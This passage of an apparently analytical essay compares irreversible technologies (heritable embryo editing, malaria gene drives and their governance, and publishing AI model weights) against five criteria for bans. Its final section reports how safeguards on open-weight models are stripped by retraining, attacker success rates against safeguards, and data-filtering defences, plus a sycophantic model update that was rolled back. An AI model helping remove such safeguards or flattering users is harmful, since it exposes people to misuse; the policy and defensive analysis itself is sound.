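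The result depends on the population not growing. If every carrier had three children, the edit would have only a 24% chance of ever dying out. The result also depends on how many people use the technology. In a stable population, each carrier has one carrier child on average, so if clinics made the same edit in 10,000 embryos, there would still be about 10,000 carriers after ten generations, descended from fewer of the original families. An edit in both copies of a gene passes to every child, which delays the losses by a generation.

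Descendants could also choose not to pass on the edit. A carrier who used in vitro fertilisation (IVF) could have doctors test the embryos and select one without it, as some carriers of disease genes do now. An edit is therefore reversible within a family, one generation at a time, if the family wants to reverse it. A government that tried to remove an edit from a whole population would have to control who had which children, and preventing such control is one reason for the bans.

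The summit organisers' objection holds for an edit that has become common. For the few experimental births that might come first, the possible harm to the children is a stronger objection.

### A heritable change that the law allows

British law permits one kind of heritable change. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA, which contains 37 genes, compared with roughly 20,000 in the nucleus. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In the method used at Newcastle, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from both, and place the parents' nuclear DNA in the donor's egg. The child gets nearly all of its genes from the parents but has the donor's mitochondria.

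Parliament approved regulations for this in 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the House of Commons. The regulations use a power in the 1990 Act that lets ministers widen the definition of a permitted embryo only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. A clinic needs a licence, and the regulator decides on each patient separately. This staged process was slow, and the Newcastle doctors did not report the first results until July 2025.

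Eight children, four girls and four boys, had been born to seven women. None showed signs of mitochondrial disease. The proportion of faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, and disease usually appears only at much higher levels. One child developed a heart-rhythm problem that responded to treatment, and another had seizures that stopped without treatment. These results are encouraging, but the group is very small. If the procedure caused serious disease in a quarter of children, there would still be a one in ten chance that all eight would escape it.

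Only mothers pass on mitochondria, so a girl born through mitochondrial donation will pass the donor's mitochondria to all her children, and her daughters will pass them on again. Each child has about an even chance of being a daughter, so the number of women who can pass on the donor's mitochondria changes over generations in the same way as the number of people carrying a nuclear edit. The two changes therefore last about equally long. British law licenses mitochondrial donation but makes heritable nuclear editing a crime, so something other than how long the changes last must explain the different treatment.

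Those who defend treating mitochondrial donation differently from heritable genome editing say that it replaces a faulty component with a natural one from a healthy woman, does not alter the nuclear genes that shape appearance and personality, and is useless for enhancement. These reasons are sensible, and they concern safety and eugenics.

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies did propose a rule based on heritability itself. It recommended that the first trials of mitochondrial donation use only male embryos, because boys could not pass the change on. The risk to each child would have been much the same for either sex, so the restriction was based on what might happen to later generations. The committee was willing to reconsider once there was evidence from the boys, so even this restriction was provisional. The FDA clause has prevented any such trial.

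### Calls for a moratorium

Scientists who thought He Jiankui had acted recklessly disagreed about how to respond. The organisers of the second summit, which opened in Hong Kong just after the announcement, said that clinical trials were still too risky but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them (quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Many readers took the statement as encouragement.

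The proposal for a five-year moratorium that Macintosh later criticised appeared in *Nature* in March 2019. Its signatories included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, two of the scientists who developed CRISPR. The presidents of the US National Academies of Sciences and Medicine and of Britain's Royal Society replied in the same journal. They agreed that nobody should proceed without broad social consensus, but instead of adopting the moratorium they promised an international commission to work out what a responsible path would require.

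In September 2020, the commission concluded that no one should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without introducing unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child of their own. Doctors would change the faulty gene only to a version already common in healthy people. The academies passed the report to a committee of the World Health Organization, according to the NIH, the US medical research agency. Until the evidence exists, the commission's conditions forbid as much as the moratorium would have, so the dispute was largely about whether to announce a ban before setting the conditions for lifting it.

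In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium. According to Foong's *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, they argued that the medical need is doubtful because embryo testing and donated eggs or sperm already exist, and that editing errors could have irreversible effects on the child and later generations. The groups represent people who develop gene therapies for patients already born, and they worried that premature embryo editing would damage that field. They have a commercial interest in keeping that work separate from embryo editing, but independent scientists raise the same safety concerns.

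### The 2026 embryo study

A year later, new experiments provided much better data for the safety argument. Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University compared CRISPR, which cuts both strands of DNA, with base editing, which nicks one strand and changes a single letter. They edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin, in embryos that nobody intended to implant.

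*Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) appeared online on 1 June, before peer review. Of 77 cells from 13 embryos given the base editor as a protein, 61% had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. The researchers found no large deletions at the target sites in base-edited embryos. In the CRISPR embryos, 17 of 48 tests could not recover the target DNA, which can mean that a long stretch of DNA or the whole chromosome was lost.

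Other results were worse. Seven of the nine embryos suitable for the comparison were mosaics, meaning that their cells differed at the edited gene. Eight of 25 embryos reached the later stages of early development when the researchers injected the editor into fertilised eggs as a protein, but none of 19 did when they injected RNA instructions for making it.

The version that *Nature* published on 9 September was more cautious. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, large deletions did occur after base editing, though much less often than with CRISPR, and the method is not safe for clinical use. The published title also omits the words "without chromosomal alterations", as the reference in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026) shows.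 Anyone who had relied on the preprint to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in June would have acted on a finding that was revised three months later. Option value depends on this kind of learning, which happened while bans on such pregnancies were in force.

Most of the public reaction came before that correction. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon, called the method promising. Greg Neely of the University of Sydney said the research would go down in history and was more careful and ethical than earlier attempts (Wang, 2026, *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑*). Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that Egli's team might have broken it, which could open the way to enhancement. Egli disagreed, because the study had shown toxicity that nobody could justify without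 a medical need.

The geneticist Fyodor Urnov doubted there was much need for embryo editing. He told Zimmer that IVF clinics already screen embryos for genetic disease, and asked why anyone would prefer a technique "that we can never truly de-risk". He expected it to appeal mainly to people who want to improve babies. The funding gives his suspicion some support. Nucleus Genomics, which will support the next stage of Egli's research, sells embryo screening that includes predictions of height and intelligence. Its chief clinical officer, Nathan Treff, is a co-author of the study. In The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, the bioethicists Emily Packard Dawson and Lainie Friedman Ross argued that publicising such work before peer review makes embryo editing seem safer and more inevitable than it is. They also wrote that only a few countries have restricted the science, which is hard to reconcile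 with the survey by Baylis and colleagues.

In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, the stem-cell scientist Knoepfler (2026) supported laboratory work like Egli's but wanted at least a temporary moratorium on pregnancies from edited embryos. Laws such as Britain's already allow the research but prohibit the pregnancies, which partly addresses Macintosh's worry that a ban would stifle research. In June, the University of Cambridge (2026) announced its own base-editing study, which showed that human embryos need a gene called NANOG to develop.

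### What evidence could lift the bans

To satisfy the 2020 commission, scientists would have to show that they can reliably edit every cell of an embryo without causing harmful changes elsewhere in the genome. They would also need a way to check each embryo before implanting it, which is difficult because its cells can differ genetically (mosaicism). A clinic typically removes about five cells from an embryo of a hundred or more. If one cell in ten carried a dangerous error, a sample of five would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Testing all the cells would destroy the embryo. The sample also comes from the part that becomes the placenta, so it may not match the cells that become the child.

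Some evidence about safety can come only from births. Ana Iltis, a bioethicist at Wake Forest University, warned in Zimmer's article that harmful effects might not appear until after birth. If one edited child in a hundred suffered serious harm, doctors would need about 300 births to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and effects on adults would take decades to emerge. Laboratory research can therefore justify a first trial without proving that editing is safe. A legislature would eventually have to accept the remaining risk, as the British Parliament did with mitochondrial donation, or keep the ban permanently.

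Good safety data would remove the objection about safety and much of the objection about permanence, since few people mind that a harmless change may last. It would also weaken the argument about consent, because most children could be expected to accept their parents' choice. It would not affect the objection that nobody should choose a descendant's genes, which does not depend on safety. Fear of eugenics would probably grow, because a safe and reliable method is far more useful for enhancement than one that destroys chromosomes.

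If heritable editing were shown to be safe, the legal steps needed to allow it would differ between countries. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention makes no exception for safe edits, so the parties would have to amend it. In Britain, the government can widen the definition of a permitted embryo by regulation only for mitochondrial disease, so allowing edits to nuclear genes would require a new Act. In the United States, Congress could unblock applications by leaving one clause out of a spending bill, and the FDA would then judge them on safety and effectiveness. In a 2021 review, the legal scholar Gary Marchant expected national laws to diverge if heritable editing proved safe.

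## Why gene drives are restricted but not banned

Governments have banned editing embryos for a pregnancy, but they have repeatedly declined to ban gene drives, relying instead on licences, risk assessments and non-binding guidance. If permanence were enough to justify a ban, they would have banned gene drives first, because a gene drive spreads until almost every member of a population carries it, while a neutral edit in one human family will probably vanish within a few generations.

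### How a gene drive spreads

Offspring normally inherit one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, but a gene drive made with CRISPR biases which copy they get. The drive contains the gene for an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a guide that directs the enzyme to the same place on the partner chromosome. In the cells that make eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying from the intact one, drive included. An animal that inherited one copy of the drive then has two in those cells, so nearly all its offspring inherit it.

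If the copying succeeds in a fraction c of these cells, such a parent passes the drive to a fraction (1 + c)/2 of its offspring. With c = 0.95 that is 97.5%, consistent with the figure of more than 90% in GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026).

Suppose that the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm. Let q be the drive's share of all copies of that gene in the population. A proportion q² of the animals then have two copies of the drive and 2q(1 − q) have one, so its share in the next generation is

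q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + c)/2 = q + c·q(1 − q)

| Generation | Gene drive (c = 0.95) | Ordinary neutral gene (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | about 1% |
| 5 | 25% | about 1% |
| 6 | 42% | about 1% |
| 7 | 65% | about 1% |
| 8 | 87% | about 1% |
| 10 | 99.8% | about 1% |

The drive passes half in generation 7 and 99% in generation 10. Malaria mosquitoes can go through ten generations in about a year.

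A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. While the drive is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy, and the drive's share grows by a factor of (1 + c)(1 − s) per generation, where c is the fraction of normal copies the drive converts in a carrier's reproductive cells and s is the fraction of offspring a carrier loses because of the drive. With c = 0.95, this factor stays above 1 until s reaches about 0.49, so a drive could invade a population while nearly halving the number of young each carrier leaves. Natural selection would quickly remove an ordinary gene that harmful.

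The model leaves out distance, which slows the spread, and resistance. Resistance can arise when a cell rejoins the cut ends instead of copying the partner chromosome, and the repair changes the target site so that the drive can no longer cut it. In an early cage experiment with malaria mosquitoes, a drive became more common for a few generations and then declined as resistant versions of the gene took over. A drive can therefore die out by itself, though the resistant mutations remain.

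### The doublesex experiment

In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported a gene drive that resistance did not stop. It targeted *doublesex*, a gene that controls sexual development in *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main malaria mosquitoes in Africa. The target sequence barely varies between mosquitoes, probably because most changes to it are harmful, so resistant mutants are unlikely to thrive. Males with the drive and females with one copy are fertile, but females with two copies develop some male features, cannot bite and lay no eggs.

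The team set up two cages, each with 300 ordinary females, 150 ordinary males and 150 males carrying one copy of the drive, so the drive's starting share was 12.5%. In one cage, every mosquito carried the drive by generation 7, and the population collapsed in generation 8. In the other cage, these events took until generations 11 and 12. The simple formula would put the drive above 99% in generation 6, so it somewhat overestimates how fast the drive spreads, mainly because it ignores the sterile females.

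In later trials with much larger cages and mosquitoes of mixed ages, the populations also collapsed within a year. This is good evidence that the drive works as its designers intended, but cage trials cannot establish what would happen to a whole region if one of its most common mosquitoes disappeared. Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

### European law: irreversible, so apply for a licence

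Legislators can recognise that an act may be irreversible and still allow it, as the European Union did in its 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms. The preamble says that living organisms may reproduce in the environment and cross national borders, and that the effects of a release "may be irreversible", but the directive sets out how to get permission for a release.

Anyone who wants to release a modified organism, for an experiment or for sale, must submit an assessment of the risks to health and the environment and wait for written consent. Under the preamble's step-by-step principle, a developer reduces containment and increases the scale only if the previous step went well. Legislators thus used irreversibility as a reason to examine each release in advance, and put the burden of proof on the applicant.

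The procedure suits a modified maize plant better than a gene drive. Consent to market an organism lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal, but a gene drive would keep spreading after the consent expired. The step-by-step principle is also harder to apply to a gene drive. A field trial of maize can be small because the farmer can plough up the plot, but according to the table above, a trial that makes up 1% of the local mosquitoes would eventually have the same result as a full release. The World Health Organization's guidance for modified mosquitoes recommends phases that run from the laboratory through confined trials to open release. For a self-sustaining drive, the last phase begins when the first uncontained mosquito breeds.

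In January 2020 the European Parliament asked the EU to press for a global moratorium on releasing gene drives, including in field trials. The resolution was not binding, and the EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms still governs releases.

### What the Biodiversity Convention decided

The main international forum is the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a treaty with 196 parties, not including the United States. Its Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers modified organisms that cross borders. An exporter needs the importing country's consent before the first shipment of an organism intended for release, and that country can demand a risk assessment. These duties are binding but apply only to deliberate movements. If a modified mosquito flies across a border by itself, the country it came from mainly has to notify its neighbour and consult it about a response.

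The Convention's governments came close to banning a genetic technology in 2000, when they recommended that no country approve field tests of "terminator" seeds until adequate data could justify the tests. These seeds grow into plants with sterile offspring, and critics objected mainly that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. The governments have never adopted a similar restriction on animals designed to spread, which is evidence against the view that permanence drives these decisions.

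Gene drives reached the agenda through synthetic biology, a loose term for newer kinds of genetic engineering. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) traces the issue from an expert group in 2014 to a 2015 report that warned of their "potential undesired consequences". Campaigners asked for a moratorium in 2016 and 2018.

The CBD decision of November 2018 asked governments to take a precautionary approach to gene drives because of the uncertainty. It called on them to consider a release, even an experimental one, only when:

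- someone has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case;
- measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate;
- where appropriate, somebody has sought or obtained the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities it may affect.

IP-Watch (2018) reported from the conference that the groups that had wanted a moratorium welcomed the decision, but Legal Planet argued that the text did not restrict gene drives at all. The wording supports a reading between these two, conditional permission, because "only" makes the conditions real. But a decision of this kind does not bind governments, and phrases such as "where appropriate" and "sought or obtained" give a government that dislikes the third condition plenty of room to avoid it. The conference in Egypt, where delegates agreed on how a country might release a gene drive, ended in the same week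 that He Jiankui's edited twins became public and most of the world condemned him.

### From rules to guidance

Later decisions were less binding. *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Tsioumani and Rabitz, 2025) compares the treaty-making of the 1990s and 2000s with the conferences of 2022 and 2024. In 2022 the Protocol's parties ordered guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, with a focus on mosquitoes. In 2024 they "welcomed" the experts' text, which is titled as voluntary guidance, instead of adopting it. The parties chose not to amend the Protocol's mandatory criteria for risk assessment.

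The guidance still has some legal effect. According to Tsioumani and Rabitz, it counts as a recognised technique that governments must take into account when they assess a release under the Protocol. The Gene Drive Network, which supports the research, praised the guidance's case-by-case approach. The guidance concentrates on mosquitoes, although scientists are also working on drives against rodents.

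The 2024 conference also ended a process for spotting risky developments early. An expert group had identified five topics for governments to consider, including gene drives and vaccines that spread by themselves through wildlife. Governments only "noted" this work and turned to a plan to help poorer countries build expertise in synthetic biology.

The most recent round of negotiations ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. In August, negotiators had left much of the text in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. In the draft decision, CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026), they had not settled whether governments would adopt the plan or only take note of it, or whether to call it voluntary. A companion CBD draft had brackets around the clause calling for a precautionary approach to releases into the environment. The Third World Network, which wants stricter rules, reported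 that negotiators had deferred much of the argument to Yerevan.

Governments at COP17 adopted decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The announcement mentions no moratorium. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long account of the main results, has no heading for synthetic biology, though a ban agreed by 196 parties would probably have had one. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026) describes the same pattern across the conference, where important decisions passed but more far-reaching commitments were weaker by the end.

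Tsioumani and Rabitz attribute the shift mostly to changing interests. In the 1990s few developing countries had a biotechnology industry, so many saw only risks in it, and the European Union wanted international rules as strict as its own. Brazil, China and India have since become major producers. The EU has been considering looser rules for some edited crops, while several African countries, Australia and New Zealand are looking at gene drives as a possible remedy for disease or invasive species. Environmental groups have also turned their attention to climate change. Nonbinding guidance could instead be a step toward binding rules, as voluntary guidelines from 2002 were for a 2010 protocol on sharing genetic resources. Tsioumani and Rabitz reject this explanation because governments are also removing topics from the agenda. Two conferences are limited evidence of a trend, but the drafts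 for Yerevan fit their account better than the alternative.

### The vote at IUCN

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, public agencies and conservation groups, came much closer to a moratorium. At its congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members voted on the motion *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, which described such engineering as irreversible. The motion needed separate majorities among government and non-governmental members, and it narrowly failed. The congress did adopt a policy on synthetic biology that allows each use to be judged separately.

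The motion's text and proposed amendments show how divided the members were. Although the motion called for a moratorium, one passage contains the usual argument against it, that the Cartagena Protocol, the 2024 guidance and the World Health Organization's framework already provide a way of assessing the risks.

An IUCN moratorium would not have bound any government. The vote is still useful evidence because the appeal to irreversibility narrowly failed to win a majority even though members could support a moratorium without having to enforce it or give up a project of their own.

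### Why the ban failed

Gene drives have not been banned partly because the Convention's parties decide by consensus. They have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, so a few determined governments can block a moratorium. Without agreement, each country can license a release under its own law, which leaves the decision to the most optimistic government, as in the model by Bostrom and colleagues. But the consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because IUCN votes by majority and its motion failed too.

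Malaria explains more of why gene drives have not been banned. The World Health Organization estimated that the disease killed 610,000 people in 2024, about 95% of them in its African region, where most of the dead were children under five. If a gene drive prevented only a tenth of these deaths each year, a five-year delay would result in about 300,000 more deaths. The governments asked to give up gene drives include those whose countries would benefit most from them. A moratorium on editing embryos, by contrast, delays a treatment that few couples need.

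Delay leads to deaths only if the drive would otherwise be ready, a condition that supporters of this argument tend to overlook. If researchers need another five years of laboratory work anyway, a five-year ban on releases would not directly lead to any deaths, unless it discouraged funding for that work, as Macintosh feared for embryo editing. Tanzanian scientists have made a mosquito with parts of a drive in a secure laboratory, and *Malaria control*, a November 2026 SciDev.Net explainer, describes gene-drive research as "nearing Africa". So the harm from a moratorium today is mostly in the future, but it grows as the work advances.

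Other methods also compete with gene drives. In the September 2026 essay *Mosquitoes are a choice*, Rosen argues that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people lack only the courage to use it. This is too strong a claim for gene drives, since the evidence for them comes from cage experiments. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues more cautiously that drives could transform the response to malaria, but that countries need evidence before they can weigh the benefits against the risks.

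Opponents of gene drives have not identified a likely catastrophe. Biologists who reviewed the ecology of *Anopheles gambiae* found no predator that depends on it alone. If a drive failed after some years, people would have lost part of their natural immunity, and malaria could return with more severe cases. This would be serious, but public health services could prepare for it.

The case against a drive in rats is stronger. New Zealand wants to eradicate its invasive rats, but a few stowaways on a ship could carry a drive to continents where rats are native and other animals eat them. Because of this risk, Kevin Esvelt, one of the first scientists to propose CRISPR gene drives, later warned against using self-sustaining drives for conservation. A rule covering all gene drives would treat rats and mosquitoes alike, which is a good argument for judging them separately.

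### Drives that stop, and drives that someone could reverse

Governments are also less inclined to ban gene drives because researchers say they can build drives that stay near where they are released. The evidence for this is much stronger for some designs than for others.

The best-tested method works without a gene drive. The British company Oxitec releases male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their female offspring, and the gene dies out unless the company keeps releasing more. Field releases have reduced local populations of the mosquito species that carries dengue. In 2024, Oxitec began similar releases in Djibouti with a species that carries malaria. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces research intended to inform larger studies.

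In a split drive, the cutting enzyme and its guide sit at different places in the genome, and only one of them gets copied. The other passes to half the offspring like an ordinary gene, so the drive weakens as the two parts separate. A daisy-chain drive has several elements, each of which drives the next, but nothing drives the first. Split drives work in laboratory insects, while the evidence for daisy chains comes mostly from computer models.

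Threshold drives spread only when they are already common. Researchers in California rearranged fruit-fly chromosomes so that many offspring of crosses between altered and ordinary flies died. Whichever type was rarer lost a larger share of its young to these crosses. The altered flies took over a cage when they started well above half the population and disappeared when they started well below it. A few that strayed into a neighboring population would therefore die out, and releasing enough ordinary flies could reverse the whole change. This is the closest thing to a reversible gene drive, and it has been shown to work in caged flies.

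Scientists have also tested ways of stopping a drive that is already spreading. In 2021 members of the group that built the *doublesex* drive prevented a caged mosquito population from collapsing by adding mosquitoes that make a protein that blocks the cutting enzyme. An American team used a second genetic element in fruit flies to delete a drive and take its place. Both methods require another engineered release, which would have to catch up with the first across perhaps half a continent. Neither restores the original wild population, because each leaves its own DNA behind.

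Even a paper from supporters, Gene Drive Network's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026), describes localised gene drives against invasive species as "still largely at proof-of-concept stage". A drive that fades or stays local also has to be released repeatedly, village by village, which is slow and expensive in the places where malaria is worst. A permanent, spreading drive is attractive because a small release could be enough.

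### A permission withdrawn in Burkina Faso

Burkina Faso shows how much conditional permission depends on being able to stop. Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, had worked there for more than a decade. It planned to release sterile male mosquitoes first, then males whose offspring are mostly male, and finally mosquitoes with a gene drive. It released sterile males in the village of Bana in 2019. In August 2025, with approval from the national regulators, it released males of the second type, which carried no drive.

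The authorities sealed the project's facilities within days. On 22 August the military government ended all of the project's work in the country and ordered the remaining samples destroyed. Local groups had long objected to the risks and to foreign control of the research, and false rumours about the project were circulating online. Tsioumani and Rabitz also note that elite organisations based in the United States dominate gene-drive research, which leaves open who would benefit and who would bear the risk.

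Regulators had examined the release and found it acceptable, so supporters can fairly call the decision political. But the order worked, because the mosquitoes already outside could not spread their modification through the population and would soon die out. If the same government had changed its mind two weeks after the release of a gene drive, closing the laboratory and arresting the staff would not have stopped the drive from spreading, eventually into Mali, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. Permission in stages worked here because the consortium was still at a stage the government could cancel.

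### Five criteria from the precedents

The same five considerations recur in environmental law, the bans on heritable genome editing and the rules on gene drives, though no statute lists them together and no court applies them as a checklist.

The effect persists without further action. The 2001 directive relies on this persistence where it states that organisms reproduce. Persistence was also among the objections to heritable editing at the 2015 summit.

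Gene drives spread beyond the control of whoever releases them, and they are the clearest example of the cross-border effects that the directive and the summit's organisers both mention.

The condition that nobody can practicably recall what has been released comes from the Australian *Telstra* judgment, and the events in Burkina Faso show why it matters so much to a regulator.

*Credible evidence points to grave harm.* The judges in *Pfizer* and *Telstra* required more than conjecture, and the word "threats" in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration implies the same requirement.

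A ban is easier to justify when no lesser measure would do. The judgment on the Danube dams and the London Protocol's rules on dumping permits both depend partly on whether an alternative exists. The 2018 decision on gene drives calls for assessment and safeguards rather than prohibition.

| Criterion | Virginiamycin in animal feed (banned) | Heritable genome editing (banned in most surveyed countries) | Gene drive against malaria mosquitoes (not banned) |
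|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | Partly | Yes in the person, often not in the population | Yes, unless resistance defeats it |
| Spreads beyond control | Yes | Only to descendants | Yes |
| Cannot be recalled | Partly | Yes in the person | Yes, on present evidence |
| Credible evidence of grave harm | Yes | Yes, to the child | Not so far |
| No lesser measure would do | Yes, in the court's view | Disputed | No |

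None of the three bans meets all five conditions. The ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin comes closest. Nobody can collect resistant bacteria once they have spread, but resistance often declines when farmers stop using a drug, as it did in Denmark, which banned virginiamycin before the rest of the EU. Heritable editing does not meet the condition on spread, at least for the first few births, and Macintosh would say that an ordinary safety review is enough instead of a ban.

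Of the three cases, the gene drive best meets the first three criteria, which are the ones that make an act irreversible. It is also the only one that governments have refused to ban. The case for a ban lacks evidence of grave harm and proof that testing and local designs are not enough. A self-sustaining drive in rats would come closer to justifying a ban, because it could threaten a native species across continents. Even then, a government would have to explain why it could not require a threshold drive instead, or keep using traps and poison.

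## Whether releasing model weights meets the same criteria

As with a gene drive, nobody can take back a model's weights after publication. Credible evidence of grave harm is the hardest criterion to judge.

### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who seem to be planning a crime. It can also correct a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to the copies other people run.

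*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made anyone replace the old one. Tse and colleagues point out that this also affects people who never chose the model. Many products may rely on the same few open models, and a fix reaches each product only if its maker installs it.

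A developer can publish safety filters along with a model, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. They can also leave out watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model's output as machine-made. Safeguards trained into the model are not much harder to remove. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times removed those of Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware.

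Developers also have imperfect control over hosted models, so they give up less by releasing weights than this list suggests. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds about 7% of the time. But a company that monitors its servers can stop an attacker before the tenth attempt. If it notices three in ten failed attempts and closes the account each time, the attacker's chance of succeeding falls from 50% to 19%, though a persistent attacker could raise it again by opening new accounts. An attacker with a local copy can keep trying indefinitely without the developer ever knowing.

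### A file that does nothing by itself

A gene drive or a resistant bacterium does its damage without human help, but a model's weights cause harm only when a person uses them. In this respect, weights are more like a set of instructions than an organism. But Bostrom and colleagues also counted publishing the instructions for a gene drive as a permanent step. Once millions of people can obtain the weights, a developer has to expect that a few will mean harm.

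Nobody keeps a central record of where copies of released weights go. One programmer told the Financial Times that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 altered models without the original safeguards, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. One person can account for several downloads, and most users presumably wanted a chatbot that refused less often. Still, the companies that trained the original models had no say in how they were altered or who downloaded the altered versions.

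Weights also spread differently from gene-drive mosquitoes, which can cross into a country that has refused them. A model reaches only people who want it, but refusing it doesn't protect anyone from its users, who can, for example, use an open model to attack a hospital that has never downloaded one.

Hardware limits who can use the most capable models. Tse and colleagues argue that running and retraining the largest ones takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, fills 500 gigabytes, many times the memory of a home graphics card. This is a real obstacle for a teenager with a home computer but a smaller one for a criminal group that can rent machines by the hour, and it shrinks as chips get cheaper and small models improve.

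Newer models also replace old ones quickly. *Beyond the Binary* notes that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. If a model becomes obsolete within a year or two, it may stop being dangerous even though copies of its weights remain.

This would be true only if the danger faded as the model became outdated. If a better open model replaces a dangerous one, nobody needs the old file any more, but the danger has grown. If the better model is closed and well guarded, the old file may remain the most capable tool that a criminal can use unobserved.

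An old model becomes harmless only when defences catch up. That may take days for a software flaw but years for an engineered virus. In the meantime, the model may improve as people retrain it or connect it to better tools.

### Whether engineering can change the answer

Developers usually train a model on a vast amount of text and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so someone who undoes the refusal training can get it back. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep that knowledge out from the start.

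The researchers focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and tested the models' knowledge of it with harmless questions on related subjects. A program searched the training documents for terms on a long list, such as "pathogen". In the stricter of two versions, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In the other version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

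On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their general knowledge was unaffected. The team then retrained the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of material they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such retraining, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly disabled one of the alternative safeguards, did not restore the filtered models' biology knowledge.

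O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their own retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, even though its contents were fairly harmless. A dangerous dataset would require experts who are much harder to hire. If they are right, filtering makes it much more expensive to give a model dangerous knowledge, which would stop many amateurs but not a government.

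The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a document. Adding a second kind of safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. This weakness matters less where the information is easy to find, because the attacker could read it directly.

It is harder to say whether the method would work on the most capable models. The models in the experiment were small and, by design, not competitive with others of their size. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from harmless ones, which Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also doubt that filtering suits cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

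OpenAI's result was less encouraging. It trained gpt-oss on about half as much text from several biology datasets, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the model knew about as much biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. The two results are compatible because facts recur across many documents, so halving a dataset probably leaves most of them in.

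Filtering the data also keeps the knowledge from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, and training a second, unfiltered model for them would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes training a single model whose dangerous knowledge is stored in removable parts.

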